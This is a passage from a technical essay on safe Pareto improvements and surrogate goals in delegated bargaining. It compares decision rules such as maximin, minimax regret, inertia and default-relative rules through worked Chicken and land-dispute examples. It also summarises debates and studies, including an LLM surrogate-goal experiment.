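With the original range, maximin and minimax regret both pick softened delegation. Alice's largest regret from choosing it is 1.65 − 0.6 = 1.05, which she would have if *q* were 0.95. Her largest regret from committing is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which she would have if *q* were 0.6. With the narrower range, maximin still picks softened delegation, but minimax regret picks the commitment.

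Under maximin, Alice prefers softened delegation to the commitment whenever the lower end of the range is below 0.8, however high the upper end is. Under minimax regret, she prefers it whenever the midpoint of the range is below 0.8, which is true of the wider range (0.775) but not the narrower one (0.85). For these options, minimax regret gives the same answer as an ordinary estimate of *q* at the midpoint, so Alice still needs to form a view about Bob.

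Whether softened delegation improves on the default also doesn't affect either rule's choice. If Alice loses the option of plain delegation, every other figure in the table stays the same. Maximin picks softened delegation because its value doesn't depend on *q*, and any other option with a guaranteed value above 0.6 would do better. For example, if Bob would sign the contract for both to swerve, Alice can get a value of 1 at every *q*. All four rules then reject softened delegation, although the contract is not an SPI. An agent who follows the opposite rule, maximizing the best case instead of the worst, picks the commitment from the original three options.

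### Is the caution reasonable?

Maximin looks extreme when a small risk is weighed against a large gain. If *q* lies between 0.79 and 1, the commitment is worth at least 0.53 and possibly 2. Under maximin, Alice still chooses softened delegation, giving up as much as 1.4 to avoid a possible loss of 0.07. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes the rule as suitable for a game against nature, in which nature picks the probabilities to hurt the agent. That description doesn't fit Bob, who pursues his own interests and does not aim to hurt Alice.

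The best reply comes from a theorem in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). They prove that an agent's preferences meet certain conditions exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. Her preferences determine that set, which need not contain every probability she can imagine. So if Alice would accept the small risk for the large gain, her set contains no probability as low as 0.79. This makes maximin less extreme, but also less useful as advice. Alice wanted a rule for deciding how cautious to be, and on this reading she must already know that before she can say what the set is.

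Another objection is that maximin violates the *independence axiom* of standard decision theory. According to the axiom, if an agent prefers *a* to *b*, she should also prefer a lottery between *a* and some third option *c* to the same lottery between *b* and *c*. Gilboa and Schmeidler answer with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with known proportions. No single probability fits this pattern, but maximin does, because in the worst case the unknown urn contains few balls of the chosen colour.

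A fair coin toss between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The mixture hedges between the two bets and is thus better than either alone. The full independence axiom rules out preferring the mixture for this reason. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when *c* has the same value in every state, since mixing in a constant provides no hedge.

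The problem appears when choices come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. An agent who thinks the chance of heads could be anything, and who applies maximin to each bet separately, refuses both because each might lose her 10 in expectation. Accepting both would have earned her 5 for certain. If she knows the second bet is coming, she can avoid this mistake by comparing whole plans. The permissive rules have a milder version of the problem because they allow her to refuse each bet but don't require it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule can be a legitimate guide even if it permits her to refuse both.

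Gilboa and Schmeidler trace minimax regret to Leonard Savage's work of 1954. Maximin depends only on the worst case, whereas minimax regret also counts the gains an agent might miss. Its main weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option it recommends. For example, with the same range from 0.6 to 0.95, a bookmaker might offer Alice a side bet if she commits to Dare. She would win 1 more if Bob's side swerves and lose 6 more if it dares, so committing with the bet is worth 3*q* − 11(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 11.

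| Option | Value at *q* = 0.6 | Value at *q* = 0.95 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened delegation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Commitment to Dare | −0.8 | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| Commitment with the side bet | −2.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Alice turns down the bet, which has by far the largest regret. But the offer raises her regret from softened delegation, and under minimax regret she should now commit without the bet. Under maximality and E-admissibility, a new option can make an old one impermissible but can't make an impermissible one permissible. Under minimax regret, it can do both. Because regret measures missed opportunities, a defender can say that a new opportunity ought to matter, but this means that Bob could talk Alice out of a commitment, or a bookmaker could talk her into one, by offering her something she will refuse.

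If Alice can randomize, she should also no longer choose softened delegation for certain under minimax regret. If she commits with probability 3/7 and softens otherwise, her regret is at most 0.6, compared with 1.05 for softening alone. Under maximin, she should still soften for certain.

### Uncertainty about delegated play

So far Alice has been unsure only about *q*. SPIs were meant for players who can't assign probabilities to delegated play at all, and for them even the case against plain delegation is weaker. Suppose Alice allows every distribution over the four ways delegated play could end, including those with no chance of a crash, while *q* again lies between 0.6 and 0.95. Under the distribution where her side is certain to win, plain and softened delegation are both worth 2 and the commitment is worth at most 1.65. Plain delegation is E-admissible because it is among the best options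 under that assignment. Maximality as defined above permits it too, because softened delegation isn't strictly better under every assignment. Walley's own version, as Schervish and colleagues note, also excludes an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. With that condition, softened delegation rules out plain delegation again.

An agent who uses maximin, meanwhile, switches to committing to Dare and so rejects the SPI, because softened delegation is worth −1 if a crash is certain, while the commitment is never worth less than −0.8. The agent would choose softened delegation again if softening reduced the loss from a crash from 5 to less than 0.8 instead of to 1. Minimax regret narrowly favours softened delegation, whose largest regret is 2.65, against 2.8 for the commitment.

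## Which rules give the default a special role?

Under maximin and minimax regret, having plain delegation as an option did not affect Alice's choice between softened delegation and the commitment to Dare. The SPI theorem compares softened delegation only with plain delegation. A *default-relative rule*, under which the choice depends on which option is the default, would give that comparison some weight. Such a rule could close the justification gap, provided the agent has a reason to treat one option as special.

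### Filter first, then maximize

The simplest rule of this kind has two steps. Alice first keeps only the options that do at least as well as the default in every state she considers possible. If *S* is her option set and *d* is the default, she keeps

*K*(*d*) = {*a* in *S* : *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*d*, *s*) for every possible state *s*}.

She then takes the option in *K*(*d*) with the highest expected utility. The default always passes its own test, so *K*(*d*) is never empty.

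In the Chicken example, a state specifies how delegated play would end and how Bob's side would respond to a commitment to Dare. Softened delegation passes because it changes only the crash payoff, from −5 to −1. The commitment fails because, in a state where Alice would have won under plain delegation but Bob's side would defy a commitment, committing gives her −5 instead of 2. The remaining options are plain delegation, worth −0.2, and softened delegation, worth 0.6, so the rule requires the SPI.

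The contract for both players to swerve also fails, because it gives Alice 1 in the cases where she would have won 2. Softening crashes further, until they were harmless, would pass, and Alice would choose it because it is worth 0.8. The rule therefore selects the best safe improvement available, which may not be the one somebody has proposed.

The obvious objection is that the rule can lower Alice's expected payoff. Let *q* be the probability that Bob's side swerves in response to a commitment. When *q* is 0.9, committing has an expected payoff of 1.3, which is 0.7 more than softening. Whenever *q* is above 0.8, Alice loses 7*q* − 5.6 by softening instead of committing, and this loss approaches 1.4 as *q* approaches 1. The rule excludes the commitment even if the chance of defiance is only one in a million.

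But if *q* = 1, Alice gets 2 from the commitment in every possible state, which is at least as much as she could get from plain delegation. The commitment therefore passes, and the two-step rule selects it. The assumption that representatives never play a strictly dominated action makes *q* equal to 1 if Bob delegates plainly and his representative learns of the commitment in time. The proof that softened delegation is safe relies on the same assumption, which can therefore make the commitment safe for Alice too.

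Alice can prevent this by counting Bob's payoffs as well as her own in the first step. The commitment leaves Bob with 0 where he might have won 2, so it fails this test whatever *q* is. The formal theory allows either test. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer define a safe improvement relative to any partial order over outcomes, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Alice's own payoffs give one such order and the Pareto comparison gives another. They mention a group whose preferences are definite only where its members agree, and the Pareto test suits such a group well. But if Alice is choosing only for herself, she needs a further reason to reject an option because it is worse for Bob.

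### The same options with a different default

Suppose Alice's predecessor has already committed her representative to dare, and Alice can release him before the game starts. The options, payoffs and probabilities are the same as before, but the commitment is now the default. Softened delegation no longer passes, because it can end in a crash worth −1 where the commitment would have given her 2.

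| Default | Options that pass | Alice's choice | Loss if *q* = 0.6 | Loss if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delegation | Plain and softened delegation | Softened delegation | 0 | 0.7 |
| Softened delegation | Softened delegation | Softened delegation | 0 | 0.7 |
| Commitment to Dare | Commitment to Dare | Commitment to Dare | 1.4 | 0 |

The losses are measured against the best of the three options. With *q* at 0.6, Alice keeps a commitment worth −0.8 although she could have 0.6. The consequences of her options don't explain why she should soften in one case and stay committed in the other, so someone who judges options only by their consequences will reject the rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk's general definition of an SPI doesn't help defend it because, as the Center points out, the definition alone does not require the original programs to match the agents' default way of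 bargaining.

The best defence of the rule is its guarantee that Alice will never wish she had kept the default. This guarantee is valuable to a trustee whose client would sue over any loss compared with the existing arrangement but not over a missed gain. The trustee's payoffs depend on what the existing arrangement is, but her utility function should include that dependence so that she can weigh it against other things. She then needs only to maximize expected utility.

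### Bewley's inertia

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a less demanding test in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which he first circulated in 1986. Bewley's agent has imprecise probabilities and cannot rank every pair of options. His *inertia assumption* is that she leaves the status quo only for something she prefers, which for her means something with a higher expected utility under every probability assignment she considers admissible. If *M* is the set of those assignments, she may move from *d* to *a* only if

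EU_μ(*a*) > EU_μ(*d*) for every μ in *M*.

The test is closely related to the first step of the two-step rule. If *M* contains every possible assignment, one of them puts all the probability on the state where *a* does worst compared with *d*. So *a* can be at least as good as *d* under every assignment only if it is at least as good in every state. With a smaller *M*, Alice can accept an option that might turn out worse than *d*, as long as none of her admissible assignments makes this likely enough to outweigh the benefits.

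When *q* could be anything from 0.6 to 0.95, maximality lets Alice choose either softened delegation, which is the SPI, or the commitment. Inertia rules out the commitment, because it is worth −0.8 at the bottom of the range, while the default is worth −0.2. Softened delegation is worth 0.6 throughout the range, so Alice prefers it to the default and should adopt it.

The commitment also passes whenever the bottom of the range is above about 0.69. If the range is 0.75 to 0.95, for example, the commitment is worth at least 0.25. Inertia then permits the SPI without requiring it, because Bewley's assumption restricts departures from the status quo and does not rank the options an agent may move to.

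Inertia can even keep Alice from adopting the SPI. If she admits every distribution over the ways delegated play could end, softened delegation is no better under those that give a crash zero probability. She then has to stay with plain delegation, although softening could only help her. Walley's extra condition for maximality would solve this problem too, by letting her move to an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

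### Masatlioglu and Ok's theorem

Experiments have repeatedly found that people favour what they already have. For example, they often ask more for an object they own than they would have paid for it, which economists call the endowment effect. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok wanted a theory of rational choice that could accommodate such behaviour. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), they start from the choices an agent would make and work out what kind of decision rule could produce them.

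An agent in their theory faces a set of options, one of which may be the status quo. Their main theorem covers a finite number of options and places these conditions on her choices:

- While the status quo stays the same, her choices from different sets fit a single ranking.
- If she would choose *y* when *x* is the status quo, then *y* is her only choice from the same set when *y* itself is the status quo.
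- If *y* is her only choice from some smaller set with *x* as the status quo, and she would choose *y* from the larger set if there were no status quo, then she would also choose *y* from the larger set with *x* as the status quo.
- If she would never keep *x* when any alternative was available, then *x* does not influence her choice by being the status quo.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies these conditions exactly when she chooses as though she scored each option on several criteria and combined the scores into a total. The total must rise whenever one score rises and none falls. Without a status quo, she takes the option with the highest total. With a status quo, she considers only options that score at least as well as the status quo on every criterion and better on at least one. She takes the one with the highest total, or keeps the status quo if there are none.

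The two-step rule has this form if each state is a criterion, an option's score on that criterion is its payoff in that state, and the scores are weighted by Alice's probabilities, so that the total is her expected utility. With a fixed default, her choices under the rule would therefore look as orderly to an observer as those of an ordinary maximizer. Standard choice theory is the special case with one criterion, in which an agent moves to the best option and keeps the status quo only if nothing beats it.

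This shows only that favouring the default can be consistent, not that it is wise. The theorem also doesn't determine whether Alice adopts the SPI, because it leaves the criteria open. If her criteria are the payoffs in each state, softened delegation passes. But suppose she adds the criterion that a plan should not rely on a representative treating a harmless event as a disaster. Softened delegation scores worse on this than plain delegation, so she keeps the default, and her choices still satisfy every axiom.

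*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) generalizes the idea to "psychologically constrained utility maximization". The agent has one utility function throughout, but what she already owns limits which alternatives she will consider. These limits no longer have to come from a list of criteria and might, for instance, reflect habit. This makes the model a more realistic description of people, but it gives an adviser even less to recommend.

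### Valuing the difference one makes

An agent might also care about the default because she cares about the difference her choice makes. Philosophers discuss such attitudes in connection with charity, where a donor may be anxious to avoid having made things worse. Instead of averaging utilities, the agent averages a function *v* of the gain or loss compared with the default:

*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · *v*(*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*d*, *s*)).

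If *v* leaves every number unchanged, *V*(*a*) equals EU(*a*) − EU(*d*). Subtracting the same amount from every option does not change their order, so the agent maximizes expected utility and the default is irrelevant. The default becomes relevant if the agent weighs losses more heavily than gains. Suppose Alice leaves gains unchanged and multiplies losses by λ > 1. The next table shows what she gains or loses by committing to Dare instead of delegating plainly.

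| Delegated play would end with | Probability | Difference if Bob's side would swerve | Difference if Bob's side would dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both daring | 0.2 | +7 | 0 |
| Only Alice's side daring | 0.3 | 0 | −7 |
| Only Bob's side daring | 0.3 | +2 | −5 |
| Both swerving | 0.2 | +1 | −6 |

If Bob's response is independent of how delegated play would have ended, the commitment gives Alice an average gain of 2.2 when his side swerves and an average loss of 4.8 when it dares, so it is worth 2.2*q* − 4.8λ(1 − *q*) to her. Softened delegation has no losses, so it is worth 0.8 whatever λ is. She prefers softened delegation if λ is above about 2.5 when *q* is 0.9, or above about 29 when *q* is 0.99.

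Alice will therefore never keep plain delegation when she could soften it, but whether she must adopt the SPI depends on how much she minds losses. This rule is easier to accept than the two-step rule because a very small chance of defiance now counts for very little. As λ grows without bound, the rule approaches the two-step rule, under which no gain can compensate for any possible loss.

Statisticians have been debating the same kind of preference in medicine, where a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die by withholding it. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend utilities that depend on both what happens and what would have happened under the alternatives. They respond to an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a person must play Russian roulette with one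 of two guns, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7. Suppose she counts being saved by the safer gun only half as much as being saved by the other. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the safer gun scores ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 and the more dangerous one scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, so she picks the more dangerous gun, which looks absurd.

Koch and colleagues reply that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose a judge must choose between releasing people before trial and imposing cash bail, and the harm at stake is rearrest instead of death. Bail would prevent rearrest for about 14% of people and cause it for about 12%. The judge could reasonably give more weight to harm the state causes than to harm it fails to prevent, and so choose release despite the slightly higher rate of rearrest. This reply is persuasive for judges, who exercise power over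 others, but less so for Alice, who suffers the same −5 whether she crashed because she committed or because she delegated.

### Knowing what would have happened

An agent who makes such comparisons needs to know the probability of each result under each option, and also which result under one option goes with which result under another. According to Koch and colleagues, critics regard this as a central problem with counterfactual utilities. A doctor can observe how many patients survive with a drug and how many survive without it, but can never observe both outcomes for the same patient.

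Alice's choice can depend on such facts. Suppose Bob's side would defy a commitment only when delegated play would have ended in a crash anyway. The probability of defiance can still be 0.1, and the commitment is still worth 1.3 in expectation. But the commitment now never leaves Alice worse off than plain delegation would, so it passes the first step of the two-step rule and she chooses it.

SPIs avoid the problem only because the assumption about isomorphic games gives each outcome of plain delegation a definite counterpart under softened delegation. A weaker assumption would be that the representatives reach each kind of ending with the same probabilities in both cases, but that the outcome in one case is independent of the outcome in the other. Softened delegation would still be worth 0.6 and plain delegation −0.2. But Alice might then suffer a softened crash when she would have won under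 plain delegation, so softened delegation would fail the two-step rule's test. Her average gain would be 1.42 and her average loss 0.62, so if she multiplies losses by λ, she would reject the SPI when λ is above about 2.3.

An expected utility maximizer does not care whether outcomes correspond in this way, as long as their probabilities stay the same. Default-relative rules therefore make the case for SPIs more fragile in this respect. They also discourage many harmless changes. For example, if a fair coin pays Alice 1 on heads by default, the two-step rule stops her from switching to a bet that pays 1.10 on tails, even though the new bet gives her the same chance of a larger prize.

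### Cycles of trades

Gelman and Mikhaeil make the more serious charge that counterfactual utilities can turn someone into a *money pump*, an agent who pays a little for each of a series of trades and ends up with what she had at the start, minus the payments. A default-relative agent looks vulnerable because her standard of comparison may change each time she trades.

This can't happen with the two-step rule. If whatever Alice holds becomes the new default, she trades only for something at least as good in every state, and she pays a fee only if the trade remains acceptable after the fee. Her payoffs therefore can't fall in any state, whereas returning to her original position with less money would lower them in every state. An agent who obeys Bewley's inertia is safe for a similar reason, since each move raises her expected utility under every assignment in *M*.

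The argument also applies to constrained utility maximization as Masatlioglu and Ok describe it. The agent can always keep what she has, so she never moves to an option with lower utility, whatever the constraints are. The argument also covers Alice when she multiplies losses by λ. Her adjusted gain from a trade is never larger than her ordinary expected gain, so any trade that looks worthwhile to her also raises her expected utility.

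Other ways of valuing differences do lead to cycles. Someone who finds it excessive to worry so much about losses might give less than proportional weight to large gains and large losses alike. Suppose she counts a difference of 1 as 1 and a difference of 2 as only 1.5, in either direction, and can hold one of three assets whose payoffs depend on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
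|---|---|---|---|
| **Asset A** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Asset B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Asset C** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If she holds A, exchanging it for B brings a gain of 1 in two states and a loss of 2 in the third. She counts the loss as 1.5, so she values the exchange at (1 + 1 − 1.5)/3 = 1/6 and accepts. The exchanges of B for C and of C for A have the same pattern, so she accepts those too and ends up with A again, but poorer if she paid a small fee each time.

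The cycle depends on the default changing. If she always measures the three assets against A, each has a single value, so her preferences can't form a cycle. Koch and colleagues reach a matching result in a more general setting. The context-dependent preferences they define are always transitive, whereas preferences over actual outcomes can be intransitive when they depend on the menu of available options, as in regret theory.

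### Where the trades stop

Although the two-step rule keeps Alice from cycling between options, the order of the offers can determine which one she ends up with. One example is the version of Chicken from the work on token games that adds the action Concede. Here Alice is the player who can concede. Each player loses 9 in a crash, and the players can promise payments to improve the result. In one improvement, *shared gains*, a token game turns every payoff *v* of either player into 0.5*v* + 2.5. In another, *flat bonus*, the players promise different payments, which give Alice 2 more than her original payoff in every case and leave Bob's payoffs unchanged.

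| Original game would end with | Probability | Alice's original payoff | Shared gains | Flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both daring | 0.2 | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Only Alice daring | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Only Bob daring | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both swerving | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.6** | **2.8** | **2.6** |

The flat bonus and shared gains are both SPIs on the original game. With the probabilities in the table, Alice prefers shared gains. If the probability of a crash were 0.1 and that of her winning 0.4, she would prefer the flat bonus, which would be worth 4 to her, compared with 3.5 for shared gains. If she has no probabilities, she cannot take the second step of the two-step rule, and both remain options. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient algorithms for finding the best token game with payments, but somebody has to specify the objective first.

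Now suppose the offers arrive one at a time and each accepted offer becomes the default. If Alice hears the flat bonus first, she accepts it. She must then refuse shared gains, because she would get 5 instead of 7 when only she dares. If she hears shared gains first, she accepts that and must then refuse the flat bonus, because she would lose 7 instead of 2 in a crash. She can therefore end up with 2.6 when 2.8 was available. When the flat bonus is worth 4, Bob, who gains nothing from the bonus, can leave her 0.5 worse off by proposing shared gains first.

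Inertia has the same weakness. When *q* ranges from 0.75 to 0.95, Alice will leave plain delegation for either softened delegation or the commitment, but after moving to one she won't exchange it for the other. Her choices can also depend on whether offers come separately or together. If the default is to place no bets, she refuses Elga's two bets on a coin of unknown bias when they come separately but accepts them as a package.

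Alice can avoid getting stuck by measuring every offer against the original game, even after she has left it. Both improvements then still pass, and if the earlier offers stay open, she can move to whichever has the higher expected utility. But she would then be protecting herself against losses relative to a game she is no longer playing, and she would need a reason for choosing that game as her default.

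## What counts as the default, and can it be manipulated?

A rule that compares every option with the default needs a definition of the default, and "what would have happened otherwise" can mean several things. The Center on Long-Term Risk is building a benchmark to find out which parts of SPI research it can leave to AI systems. One planned task is to spot where a document conflates different notions of "what you would have done without SPIs".

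### One dispute, four defaults

Suppose Alice and Bob dispute a piece of land worth 100, and each sends a lawyer to negotiate. Alice's usual lawyer demands half, but she could instead hire an aggressive lawyer who demands 60. Bob's lawyer insists on half with probability 0.1 and otherwise accepts 40 if he has to. If the demands add up to more than 100, Alice and Bob go to court and each lose 100. Under softening, they replace the lawsuit with a hearing in which each loses 5, but they pay their lawyers as though the loss were 100, so that the lawyers bargain as before.

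Without softening, the aggressive lawyer is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 to Alice, and she does better with her usual lawyer, who gets her 50. With softening, the aggressive lawyer is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 5 = 53.5. Alice expects Bob to agree to softening, so she hires the aggressive lawyer. There are now at least four candidates for the default:

- *The true game*: what the lawyers they have hired would do without softening. This is the default in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model.
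- *Ignorance*: what Alice would have done if she had never heard of SPIs, which is to send her usual lawyer.
- *No agreement*: what the two get if they can't agree on a division, which is the lawsuit. Economists call this the disagreement point.
- *Inaction*: Alice claims nothing and Bob takes the land.

The table compares each default with two alternatives, softened delegation to the aggressive lawyer and a contract to split the land equally. It shows whether each alternative is at least as good for Alice as the default, whatever Bob's lawyer does.

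| Default | Alice's payoff if Bob's lawyer yields | Alice's payoff if he insists on half | Softened delegation (60 or −5) | Equal split (50 or 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 60 | −100 | Passes | Fails |
| Ignorance | 50 | 50 | Fails | Passes |
| No agreement | −100 | −100 | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | Fails | Passes |

If Alice filters her options this way and then maximizes expected utility, she softens under the first and third defaults and splits the land under the other two.

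How Bob judges softening also depends on the default. Compared with the true game, softening can only help him, because it turns a loss of 100 into a loss of 5. But if nobody had thought of softening, he would have had half the land for certain, whereas now he gets either 40 or −5. Softening therefore satisfies the definition of an SPI but leaves Bob worse off than he would have been without the idea.

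If the default is inaction, it also matters whose inaction counts. If it is the extortionist's, the default contains no threat. A surrogate goal is then not an improvement on the default, because the victim may still end up paying to prevent something harmless.

### Demands that rise in anticipation

Alice hired the aggressive lawyer because she expected a clash to do little damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Softening the clash did not change what the lawyers demanded, but because Alice expected it, she sent a different lawyer.

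The Center proposes two conditions to rule this out. Both start from *demand preservation*, which means that applying the SPI to a given program doesn't change what the program demands. They then add a requirement on how the player chose the program:

- *Participation independence*: the player makes the same demands as she would have made if the other player had not taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the player makes the same demands as she would have made if she had known, before setting them, that the other player would not take part.

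A player can meet the first condition but violate the second. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side wouldn't take part. Similarly, Alice's aggressive lawyer asks for 60 even if Bob refuses to soften, but she would have sent her usual lawyer if she had foreseen his refusal.

The argument for participation independence is that it leaves Bob's bargaining position no worse if he takes part than if he refuses. This is true if the aggressive lawyer has already been hired, because Bob faces the same demand either way and softening makes a clash less damaging. In program games where the players commit simultaneously, renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence, because neither player's choice of program can respond to the other's.

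The Center finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider the condition important. One benefit of the condition is that the plan can't backfire if the other side doesn't take part. An example of backfiring would be Bob refusing to soften after Alice has hired the aggressive lawyer, which leaves her expecting 44 and him expecting 26, when each could have had 50.

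The land dispute suggests another argument. Suppose Bob can show Alice, before she hires anyone, that he will never agree to softening. She then sends her usual lawyer and Bob gets 50, which is more than he can get by taking part in it. So when Alice violates foreknowledge independence, Bob has a reason to rule out softening early and publicly. He would gain nothing by doing so if her demands didn't depend on what she expected.

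### Kovarik's objection

In 2021, the researcher Vojta Kovarik made this problem his main objection to SPIs. He argued that for an SPI to work fully as intended, players and representatives must make all their other decisions as though SPIs did not exist. They have an incentive not to, and others may be unable to tell when they don't. Someone could instruct an AI system to become more aggressive and leave no trace of the change, or could gradually come to prefer tougher negotiators without noticing. Tougher representatives could also become more common without anyone intending it, because they may get better results once conflict does little harm, and people copy what succeeds.

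His example is a caravan that bandits may rob, with either real or harmless weapons. The caravan promises to respond to both in the same way. Against real weapons, it gets 3 if it gives in and −2 if it resists. Against harmless ones, it gets 4 if it gives in and 9 if it resists. If a share *e* of bandits still carries real weapons, resisting is worth 9 − 11*e* on average and giving in is worth 4 − *e*, so resisting is better when *e* is below one half. Once most bandits have switched to harmless weapons, the caravan's owner therefore wants to order it to resist everyone, which technically keeps the promise because the caravan still responds to both kinds of weapon in the same way. Bandits who expect this will keep their real weapons.

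Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about the requirement, and that it is less unrealistic than Kovarik suggested. He conceded that a problem would arise if he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years and made many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan. But an agent who immediately changes her own goals makes all her later decisions with the new goals. The problem also doesn't arise if the SPI covers a single isolated interaction, or if the representative makes every relevant decision.

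He imagined two people who send lawyers to a meeting and sign a contract to pay them according to the payoffs of the softened game. The lawyers may fully understand the arrangement. A client can beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring her. Oesterheld admitted that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer from the start, though he doubted that clients can easily tell who is aggressive. Kovarik suspected that people are better at judging this than they realize.

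Another participant in the discussion proposed a stronger promise, in which the caravan would work out how it would respond if only real weapons existed and then respond the same way to harmless ones. Kovarik agreed that this would remove the incentive to resist, but had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment. A world without SPIs might have had such a different history that nobody could say what the caravan would have done.

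Both sides therefore accept that SPIs work in some settings and fail in others, but they disagree about how common each kind of setting is. Oesterheld's examples are convincing where one decision-maker takes over everything at once. In ordinary institutions, many people make choices that affect a later negotiation, and choosing the negotiator is only the most visible of these choices.

### Keeping the representative from knowing

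A representative might also respond differently to a threat because he recognizes it as harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested ways to prevent this in language models. The surrogate threat was to burn money, and the model was supposed to respond as it would to a threat to spend the same amount on harming its user.

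In the method that performed best overall, a program calls the model up to three times. The first call checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second call rewrites the message as the ordinary threat that the threatener would otherwise have made. A third call, with no mention of surrogate goals, responds to the rewritten message. If detection and translation are perfect, this response must be the one the model would have given by default. If a single conversation contained all three steps, the model might give in less often because the earlier steps would show that no real harm will follow.

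Across 101 scenarios, the three-step method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the default responses about equally well, and both did much better than a simple instruction. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other tasks. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an old model, so the fine-tuning results may not carry over to current models.

The separation keeps knowledge of the surrogate goal out of the response, which is a large part of what Kovarik asked for. But a user who expects only harmless threats can still choose a model that rarely gives in.

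### A cheaper threat is a stronger one

A surrogate goal can also weaken the threatened party's position without anyone raising demands on purpose. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a target who can pay *R* to a threatener or refuse. If she refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, she loses *T*, which is greater than *R*. If she knows that carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, she can safely refuse, because he won't do it. Baumann therefore assumes that only the threatener knows what he would gain or lose by carrying it out, for instance in reputation.

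Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S his payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. He threatens the surrogate goal when θ_S is greater than θ_O. If *p* is the probability that he carries out the threat, the target gains

*p* · *T* · P(θ_S > θ_O)

from having the surrogate goal, because she loses nothing when he harms the surrogate.

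To find the cost, Baumann applies Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener *C*, and α between 0 and 1 measures how credible the threat is, the target pays α(*T* − *C*)/2. The cheaper the threat, the more she pays. When the threatener switches to the surrogate goal, his threat becomes cheaper by θ_S − θ_O, so the target's expected bargaining loss is

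α · E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2.

In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 0 and μ, so μ measures how attractive the surrogate goal is as a target. The next table adds the illustrative values *T* = 10, *p* = 0.1 and α = 1.

| μ | Chance that he threatens the surrogate goal | Gain to the target | Bargaining loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
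| −2 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.03 | +0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 1.03 | −0.10 |

Even at μ = 0, where the two goals are equally attractive on average, the target loses some bargaining power. The threatener knows which threat would hurt him less and picks that one, so giving him a second goal to threaten can only strengthen his position. In this example, a goal that deflects nearly all threats leaves the target worse off overall, although it would be worthwhile if *T* were much larger.

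Baumann's conclusion that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any level of attractiveness is slightly too pessimistic for his normal distributions. When μ is low, the threatener rarely chooses the surrogate goal, and when he does, it has only a slight advantage for him. The average loss in those cases approaches zero as μ falls, while the gain per deflected threat stays at *pT*, so a sufficiently unattractive surrogate goal always has a small positive net effect. But that effect may be too small to outweigh any fixed downside of adopting the goal.

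One such drawback comes from having to prove that the goal is real. As Baumann notes elsewhere, people infer what an agent values from what she does. They therefore have little reason to believe in a surrogate goal that she never spends resources on. If she does spend resources on it, she has less for what she actually cares about.

### When players choose their threats

Baumann remarks that the right disagreement point for his model is debatable. The choice matters because players can often influence what happens if they fail to agree. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cover such cases. Each player first commits to a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point from which they bargain.

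The result is simple if the players can transfer utility between them like money. In the land dispute, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what Alice and Bob get if they carry out their threats. Nash's solution gives Alice

(100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

and gives Bob the rest. If each threatens a lawsuit that would leave both with −100, they split the land equally. Now suppose Alice can prepare a nastier lawsuit, which would leave her with −108 and Bob with −120. Her share rises to 56, although in the model nobody ever goes to court. She has made the default worse for both of them and profited from it.

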